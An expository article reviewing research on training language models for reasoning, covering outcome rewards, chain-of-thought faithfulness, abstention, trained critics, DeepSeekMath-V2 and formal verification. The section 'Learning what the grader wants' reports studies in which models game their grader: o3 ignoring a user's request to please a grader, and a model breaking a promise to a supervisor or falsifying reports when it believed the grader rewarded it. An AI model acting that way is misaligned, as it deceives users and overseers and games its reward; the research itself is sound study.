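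This reply is strong for competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved so much without a critic. It fails for policy recommendations and historical interpretations, which have no answer key. Even with a key, it holds only if bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer and the key covers the response a careful person would give.

### Whether the written steps affect the answer

If rewarding answers improves reasoning, a model's written steps should contribute to its answer, and a reader should be able to check them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested both expectations by training small models on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix manipulation and logic puzzles. Its main results are for Qwen2.5-3B.

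To find out whether the steps mattered, they cut each chain off after every token and made the model answer immediately. They then calculated

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, T is the number of tokens in the chain, and p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far this is from the probability after the full chain. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given much the same answer wherever the chain stopped.

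For the second test, they deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the chain counted as sufficient. This standard is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix task, the model became more accurate while its chains of thought shrank to general plans or partial restatements of the question. On a geometry task, it wrote out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both scores rose. The two scores improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

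Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. Where at least one score was high, it was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to improve the written steps when the task requires them, but to have little effect on them when the model can learn to produce the answer directly.

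A chain can have a low CIR even when its reasoning was useful. Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1 for the first tenth of the chain and 0.9 from then on. The CIR is about 0.05 (using base-2 logarithms), although the reasoning in the first tenth produced the entire increase. If the jump came halfway through, the CIR would be 0.27. The models trained to answer directly are therefore important evidence, because they show that the low-scoring tasks could be learned without written steps. The experiment used models of at most 8 billion parameters that had no earlier training as reasoning models, so larger systems with long chains may behave differently.

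Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compared 16 larger models and concluded the opposite, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their steps. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and recorded how often the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, it changed 91% to 93% of the time on GSM8K. GPT-5.4's answer changed 8.8% of the time on GSM8K and 0.1% of the time when deciding whether a review was positive or negative.

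The two methods can disagree about the same chain. If two sentences contain the same information, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may need one of them. Kimi-K2.5, for instance, solved 2% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its reasoning, but removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Cutting the chain short would be more likely to reveal this dependence.

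The larger difference is that Yu and colleagues followed one model through training, whereas Basu and Chakraborty compared models that differ in many ways. Their two DeepSeek-R1 models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, not directly through reinforcement learning. Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its training method, so Basu and Chakraborty used the behavior of its reasoning mode to classify it as lacking reinforcement learning, which makes their evidence for a link between training and behavior partly circular.

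The o4-mini result is also questionable because the model repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time when given a review and one sentence of its earlier reasoning. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match that answer about half the time. Plausibly, o4-mini often returned no readable answer, which the formula would count as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward lowered the faithfulness of reasoning by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Overall, there is only weak evidence that this training reliably makes the written steps affect the answer.

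### Judging other people's arguments

A model trained alone can learn to reject its own faulty steps, but it never has to judge whether someone else's argument is good. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. The models had to decide whether each conclusion followed, with "undetermined" as a third option.

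Formal logic and everyday judgment differ on six of the patterns. In classical logic, the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 implies that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this because the car has nothing to do with the sum. People told that they may have cake or fruit naturally conclude that they may have cake, but standard formal systems don't allow that step.

All four reasoning models judged every argument correctly when logic and everyday judgment agreed, including arguments that were bad by both standards. The differences appeared on the other 120 arguments. The table shows how often models matched everyday judgment on these, for two pairs in which both models came from the same base model. The chat models wrote out a chain of thought before answering.

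| Model | No instruction about the standard | Told to use everyday judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reasoning | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, chat | 46.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 59.2% | 80.3% |

Without the instruction, the reasoning models mostly followed formal logic. With it, the Olmo reasoning model overtook its chat counterpart, and the Qwen reasoning model nearly caught up with its own. The reasoning models could often apply the everyday standard but didn't use it by default. Training on mathematics and logic, where answer keys use the formal standard, would explain this, although the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

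Following formal logic is not necessarily a mistake, and Ozeki and colleagues took their everyday labels from research in logic and linguistics rather than from a survey of people. But someone trying to convince a sceptic has to know what the sceptic will accept as a reason, and a model gets no practice at this when a program only compares its answers. The experiment did not test whether models reject a persuasive argument for a false conclusion, the skill a listener most needs, so the effect of solitary training on that skill is still an inference.

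### Admitting doubt

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no incentive to admit doubt. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of success. In GRPO, one lucky guess in a group of samples also makes the admissions of doubt in that group less probable. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, answering would be better than admitting doubt only when the chance of being right was above one half.

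Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the result in four small models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered by removing a necessary fact or making it vague.

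Training cut some refusal rates by more than 80%. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 2% of the altered problems, 8% of another set of unanswerable mathematics problems and 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. One altered problem gave the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers after one was erased. It left out the fact that the list began at 1, so nobody could identify the erased number. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

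To test the role of the reward, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. The same Qwen model then declined between 85% and 99% of the questions in the three unanswerable sets, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. This is good evidence that the missing incentive caused much of the problem. Adding the incentive can also make a model too cautious. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain. On *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer questions using retrieved documents, that model scored 44.9%, while the model it was trained from scored 49.1%. Much of the loss came from declining questions that other models answered correctly. Abstain-R1's training had not included retrieved documents, which may also have lowered its score.

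*AbstentionBench* (2025), a larger comparison, also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the chat models they were built on, even in mathematics and science. Their chains of thought often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were still definite. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy without improving abstention, and on one set of mathematics problems it made abstention worse.

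Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in models from six families, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. Overall, the chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering and wrote chains at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain and then kept going. In such cases, the model had found a reason to stop but had not learned to act on it, so a critic that merely repeated the objection might add little.

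In a separate experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues analyzed the responses of 83 people to 24 questions. The participants recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. Their task was easier than the models' because they were asked on the first screen whether each question was answerable, while the models had to point out unprompted that a question was unanswerable.

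These results concern unanswerable questions, and it is less clear whether reasoning models make more false statements in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes conflicting studies. One found that training models to imitate worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning reduced false statements, while either stage alone tended to increase them. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased them even after the imitation stage.

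Replacing the answer key with human raters would not necessarily help. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. Raters who don't rely on an answer lose nothing if it is wrong, so they may lack the incentive that makes real listeners careful.

### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning does give a model a reason to pay attention to one kind of evaluator, the grader that assigns its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy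 the grader and answered 4.

Such examples are hard to interpret because a capable model may suspect it is being tested and change its behavior. The grader and the user also usually want the same thing, so a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave alike. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before testing it, by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the model couldn't copy an example.

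Each test used two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The gap was

R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f),

where R is how often the copy's code showed style f. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The contrast is necessary because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same style. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and in most cases the gap correctly identified that party.

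They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how the model handled a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

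| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

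The evidence comes from a single training run. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Another possible explanation is that later versions absorbed the documents better, but the researchers examined this and several others and found none that adequately accounted for the change. The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it does not show that every such run will.

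Human speakers also study their audience, but a sceptical listener can raise an objection they did not foresee, and they then have to improve the argument or give it up. A program that only compares answers does not check the steps, so learning to satisfy it improves a model's reasoning only as far as correct answers require good reasoning. If developers replace the program with a critic that reads the steps, training rewards convincing steps, but the model may learn what that critic accepts instead of how to find its own mistakes.

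## Training generators together with critics and verifiers (2024 to 2026)

A generator can learn to exploit a critic that stays fixed. Training the critic too might prevent this, because it can learn to reject the kinds of solutions it wrongly accepted before. In 2024 researchers trained the two together mainly to make solutions easier to check. By late 2025 they were also using trained critics to improve the solutions themselves.

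### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each one is right. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied this method to grade-school math problems. Their prover sometimes had to argue for a wrong answer, which gave the verifier practice at catching false arguments.

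The goal is a prover whose solutions are checkable, and this involves two conditions. Completeness means that the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes. Soundness means that

v(x, z) = 0 for every solution z that gives a wrong answer to problem x,

where v is the verifier's estimate. Soundness covers every argument that anyone could write, not only those the prover happens to try, so an experiment can support it but can't establish it.

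Training the prover to write checkable solutions lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the 2024 prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, but must keep the solver's answer. In its other role, the translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. They prove that at equilibrium the translator is faithful to the solver and writes checkable solutions.

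On 1,024 problems similar to GSM8K, Kim and Lee's solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while their own version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The translator nearly matched the solver because it repeated the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This design protects accuracy but gives up any chance that the verifier will improve it. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. The verifier showed some sign of improvement, since the translator needed more training steps to find convincing false arguments in the second round than in the first.

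### A verifier for written proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and uses a trained verifier to improve them. A reward based on the final answer doesn't work here because proofs often have no final answer to check.

Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve its proof when the verifier told it what was wrong, so the researchers began by training a good critic.

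They collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If its score is s′ and the expert's is s, it earns

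1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its response has the right format. A verifier that gives full marks to a fatally flawed proof earns 0, and one that gives it 0.5 earns half the reward.

This reward has the same weakness as a final-answer reward. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the verifier correctly scores it 0 but identifies a valid step elsewhere as the error. The verifier still earns 1, because the reward depends only on the score. A generator that followed this critique would revise the wrong part of the proof.

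DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek trained it on analyses that experts had graded. The verifier's score reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an invented fault could now earn no reward.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both these quality grades and the reward, so part of the rise could reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that this particular model grades highly, rather than better ones.

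Shao and colleagues argue that the meta-verifier has less need of its own checker because judging a stated fault is easier than finding one. For example, someone who is told that line 12 divides by zero only has to look at line 12.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The generator's training uses both judges. It writes a proof and then an analysis of that proof, with a score, following the same instructions as the verifier. Its reward is

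R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-analysis, which is the accuracy of the generator's own score, 1 − |s′ − s|, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
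| 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure earns 0.24 here, whereas it earns nothing under a final-answer reward. If the generator's proof has probability q of being right, calling it right earns 0.24q on average from the self-assessment, and calling it wrong earns 0.24(1 − q). Calling the proof wrong therefore earns more whenever q is below one half, and it doesn't lower the score for the proof itself. Fixing a fault before finishing can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.00. The prompt also explains this and includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

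In practice, the warning's effectiveness depends on the verifier's accuracy. No mathematician reads the generator's proofs during this stage, so a flawed proof receives the full 1.00 if the verifier accepts it and the generator also calls it correct. As the generator improves, its mistakes are likely to become subtler, and a verifier that did not improve too would miss more of them.

### Keeping the verifier ahead of the generator

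To keep up, the verifier needs new proofs with reliable scores, and experts score them slowly. DeepSeek automated the scoring by spending more computation on each proof:

1. The verifier writes many separate analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts only if most assessments confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

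If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle fault, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. Training on the resulting label then makes the verifier more likely to find similar faults in a single analysis. If the verifier never notices a fault, however, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to approve the fault.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced expert scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with experts' scores in their quality checks.

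The two roles also share weights. In every round, the generator starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model trained in both roles. The finished system uses a single model for both, so it can't bring outside knowledge to the criticism, but it can apply its existing knowledge more strictly than it did before training.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 in competitions

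For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a large search. The model first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof in 64 analyses. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that listed faults, and wrote one revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. This process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

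Mathematicians graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, and the best human participant scored 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs, which is what the self-assessment reward was meant to produce.

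These results are impressive for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much training with a critic contributed. The system also had new training data, a newer base model and a very large search. Huang and Yang's pipeline had already solved as many Olympiad problems by prompting existing models to check proofs. But the developers of those models may have trained them to check proofs too, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

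DeepSeek also tested the model without the search. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, its single attempts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. When the model could revise its own proofs up to seven times, its average score on 31 harder problems rose substantially. In both tests, however, DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with it. A cleaner test would retrain the generator without the self-assessment reward, keep the data and the search the same, and have mathematicians grade the results.

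### Critics trained with an answer key

Problems with known answers allow better controlled experiments, because an answer key can check both the solution and the critic's verdict. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) each train a critic for a generator that stays fixed. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the critic to train the generator, which then answers without the critic. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to solve problems and to decide between conflicting solutions, a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate generators and critics to work as a team.

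The table gives accuracy before and after training for one model from each project. For the Generative Adversarial Reasoner and Self-Debate, "before" means the accuracy with ordinary training that uses a final-answer reward.

| System | What earns the critic its reward | Generator answering alone | Answering with critique | Was compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL | A right verdict, then also a right revised answer | Unchanged at 45.7% | 58.4% | Yes when answering, not in training |
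| RefCritic | A right verdict, then also successful revisions | Unchanged at 49.1% | 56.3% | No |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Recognizing reference reasoning and agreeing with the answer key | 56.3% to 61.3% | Not used | Roughly: 19 hours of training against 16 |
| Self-Debate | A right answer after reading two solutions | 52.7% to 56.3% | 53.6% to 61.6% | Same debate format; extra responses in training |
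| MADA-RL | A right answer, measured against the generators' accuracy | 36.1% to 36.7% | 39.9% to 41.9% | Same debate format; no matched vote |

The rows report accuracy on different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the systems. Critique-RL's figures are for MATH, RefCritic's are for the 2025 AIME, and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner's are for the 2024 AIME. The other two rows give averages over several mathematics benchmarks.

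### Teaching a critic when to object

The simplest reward for a critic is whether the generator's revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues tried this, and the resulting critics protected right answers but rarely got wrong ones fixed. They then gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. With these critics, the generator fixed more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

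For example, suppose the generator's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that when the critic objects, the generator corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils half of its right ones. If the critic never objects, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If it always objects, its average reward is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26, more than twice as much, even though accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

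Xi and colleagues concluded that a critic has to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones before it learns to give advice. In the first stage of Critique-RL, the critic is rewarded only for a correct verdict. In the second, it receives 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, the Critique-RL critic judged 85.2% of MATH solutions correctly, compared with 67.6% for a critic trained only to imitate examples. The generator's accuracy after revision was 58.4% with the Critique-RL critic and 51.8% with the imitation-trained critic. The Critique-RL critic raised accuracy by 12 points on GSM8K but by only about two on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where the imitation-trained critic lowered it.

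Each use of the critic requires three pieces of text (an answer, a critique and a revision), so Xi and colleagues compared a vote over a number of revised answers with a vote over three times as many independent ones. The revised answers did better. This comparison matches the compute used for answering reasonably well, but the training was less even. The critic had up to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the generator had none. Giving the generator the same training might have produced some of the gain without a critic, and the main comparisons don't test this.

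RefCritic started from a similar puzzle. Tang and colleagues trained a critic by imitation, and it correctly judged 80.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's solutions to the 2025 AIME. Yet its advice raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. So few of the solutions were right that, if the test used a typical sample, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%. Tang and colleagues also found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning and gave vague advice, sometimes just restating the problem.

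They solved this by having the generator try out the critic's advice. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a solution, the generator writes eight revisions, and the fraction that are correct is added to the critic's reward. Two correct revisions would bring the total to 1.25. With the full training, Qwen's accuracy rose to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when the critic spent the same number of steps learning verdicts alone.

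Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on verdicts raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.1% to 55.1%. A later stage that rewarded revisions added another 1.2 points but slightly lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

The critic can also remove solutions it considers wrong before a majority vote. This makes it possible to estimate whether RefCritic is worth its cost, even though Tang and colleagues didn't match the amount of text:

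| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Vote of 8 | Vote of 64 | Filtered vote of 8 | Filtered vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 62.0% | 65.2% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 78.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 82.5% |

The critiques average about 8,000 tokens, so filtering eight solutions takes about 64,000. The 56 extra solutions in the larger vote would use fewer tokens only if they averaged under 1,150 each, which is very short for a reasoning model on these problems. The filtered vote of eight therefore probably did better with less text. One exception was Qwen2.5-14B on the 2025 AIME, where the plain vote of 64 scored 23.3% and the filtered vote of eight scored 21.5%.

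RefCritic also gives evidence that a critic can learn to locate errors without labels showing where they are. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the trained critic scored 77.1 out of 100, compared with 68.8 for the same model without critic training. Training rewarded the critic for correct verdicts on whole solutions and for successful revisions, but never for identifying a wrong step.

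### Using the critic to train the generator

The Generative Adversarial Reasoner returns to the problem of solutions that reach the right answer but contain a faulty step. It cuts the generator's reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens, and the critic, which the paper calls a discriminator, approves or rejects each one. The generator's reward is 1 for a right answer plus the share of slices approved. A ten-slice solution with the right answer therefore earns 2.0 if the critic approves every slice and 1.8 if it rejects two. When two solutions both have wrong answers, the one with better reasoning can still earn more.

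The critic learns at the same time. Part of its reward comes from telling the generator's slices apart from slices of reference solutions by DeepSeek-R1, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The rest of its reward comes from approving slices that led to a right answer and rejecting those that led to a wrong one. This second signal is noisy because a wrong solution can contain many good steps.

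Liu and colleagues added these elements one at a time with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final-answer reward | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With a fixed critic prepared for judging slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With a critic that learns alongside the generator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

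This is good evidence that a critic used in training can improve a generator that later answers alone. An ordinary critic did not reliably help, a better prepared one helped, and one that kept learning helped more. Training took 19 hours instead of 16, an increase kept small by limiting each critique to 128 tokens. Without the limit, it took 43 hours and the result was no better.

But some of the gain may come from imitation. OpenAI's o4-mini labelled the examples used to prepare the critic, and the critic's reward encourages reasoning that resembles DeepSeek-R1's. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used the method to make a model's reasoning look like Gemini's. Human experts could distinguish the two 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% after. The model in the main experiment had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought before this training began, so less of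 the gain is likely to come from imitation, though some still could.

In one of the paper's examples, the critic reached the correct verdict but made two mistakes. The generator was working out which numbers are the difference of two positive square numbers, and decided that every odd number and every multiple of 4 qualifies. The critic rightly rejected the slice and gave 4 as a counterexample. But it accepted the claim about odd numbers, although 1 doesn't qualify either. It also suggested that the claim about multiples of 4 fails whenever a quarter of the number is the square of a prime, which is false, since 36 = 10² − 8². The verdict still gave the generator a useful signal, but a generator that had to revise its solution from the written explanation could have been misled.

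### Training a model to use disagreement

In Self-Debate, the model acts as its own critic. It first answers a problem eight times, and the training program picks two of the solutions. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. The model then reads both solutions and gives a final answer. In both rounds, right answers receive a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1. The program shuffles the order of the two solutions because the most common answer is more often right, and the model might otherwise learn to choose whichever comes first.

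Liu and colleagues explain the intended effect by extending Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, in which debating agents only count answers and so don't become more accurate on average. They add a step in which an agent evaluates what it has read and adds weight to the answers it finds convincing. If δ is the extra weight that this gives to the right answer, beyond what the agent's current belief would give it, then

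E[p_t] = p_(t−1) + δ / W,

where p_t is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t, and W is the total weight after the update.

The agent in the earlier example starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one. It reads five responses, three of them right on average, which brings the weights to 9 and 6. It then adds five more units based on its own evaluation of the responses. If it can't tell good arguments from bad, three of the five units go to the right answer, and its belief in that answer stays at 12/20 = 60%. If it is a slightly better judge and gives the right answer four units, its belief rises to 13/20 = 65%. Each later round changes its belief less, because the total weight keeps growing. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful.

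The experiments suggest that training can make debate worthwhile. Five Qwen3-8B agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 54.2% by voting on their first answers and 53.6% after a round of debate. With self-debate training, they scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debate. Both debates used twice as many responses as the corresponding vote, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why only the agents trained to debate improved. Two smaller models also gained more from debate after self-debate training.

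The model also improved when it answered alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%, though the smaller models improved by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Kuhn and Crowell's students likewise wrote better essays on their own after a year of debating. The model's gain could simply come from more practice, though. Self-debate training used up to eight second-round responses per problem in addition to the usual eight, and the main comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this extra practice from the benefit of practicing with disagreement.

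MADA-RL tries to make critics concentrate on errors that the generators make. It starts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trains three generators and three critics, changing only a small set of added weights in each. A critic reads the generators' answers and gives its own. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, its advantage is

A = 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of generators that are right).

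If one of the three generators is right, a critic gets +1.33 for a right answer and −0.67 for a wrong one. If all three are right, a critic gets 0 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one.

This formula changes the critic's incentives less than it appears to. The generators finish before the critic begins, so the critic can't affect their accuracy, and the same answer to any given question is best with or without the subtraction. Pulici and colleagues found that critics with the ordinary GRPO advantage did 0.8 points worse, a difference that was not statistically significant.

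They rely more on the rate at which critics corrected the generators' consensus. This was 19.6%, the highest of any model they tested, but the starting model reached 18.5% in the same role. Open-RS2, a version of the starting model without critic training, reached 19.3% even though it scored below the starting model overall. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence of a special skill.

The gain in the generators' own accuracy was also small, at 0.6 points. Most of the team's improvement came from the debate format, which raised even the untrained model's accuracy from 36.1% to 39.9%. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the team with voting that uses the same amount of compute. Their system used nearly 34,000 tokens per question, so such a comparison could change the conclusion.

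### Checkers that cannot be persuaded

The critics discussed so far are all language models, and a generator could learn to exploit their mistakes. For some tasks, a program can check the work by fixed rules instead. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

In their system, one model writes problems for another to solve. The writer earns more when the solver fails, which encourages hard problems but also impossible ones. Lai and colleagues therefore have the writer supply a solution as well, and set its reward to

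V × (1 − the solver's accuracy),

where V is 1 if a verifier accepts the problem and its solution, and 0 otherwise. Without V, an impossible problem would earn the maximum reward of 1. With it, the writer earns nothing for such a problem, while a valid problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75.

Lai and colleagues tested this on integrals, where checking is much easier than solving. One generated problem was to integrate (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1)/(2√x). Finding the answer, √x(eˣ − 1), takes some insight, but a computer algebra program can confirm it by differentiating. After three rounds, the solver's accuracy on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. Ordinary training on a fixed set of problems reached 38.8%. R-Zero, a similar system that treats the solver's majority answer as correct instead of using an independent verifier, reached only 30.5%. Lai and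 colleagues also tried a language model as the verifier for general mathematics, and accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.0%. A fallible verifier can therefore be useful, although it gives the writer more room to exploit its mistakes.

Lean extends rule-based checking to whole proofs. It is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes out a proof in full detail, and a program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic, however confidently the step is stated. Lean is designed to accept only valid proofs, a property known as soundness in prover-verifier games, which a trained verifier can only approach.

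The difficulty is translating ordinary mathematics into this form. According to Shao and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad with formal proofs but needed a lot of computation. A year later Seed-Prover, another formal prover, solved five of the six problems. Shao and colleagues attribute the recent progress partly to better reasoning in ordinary language, which guides the search for a formal proof. They expect each approach to improve the other.

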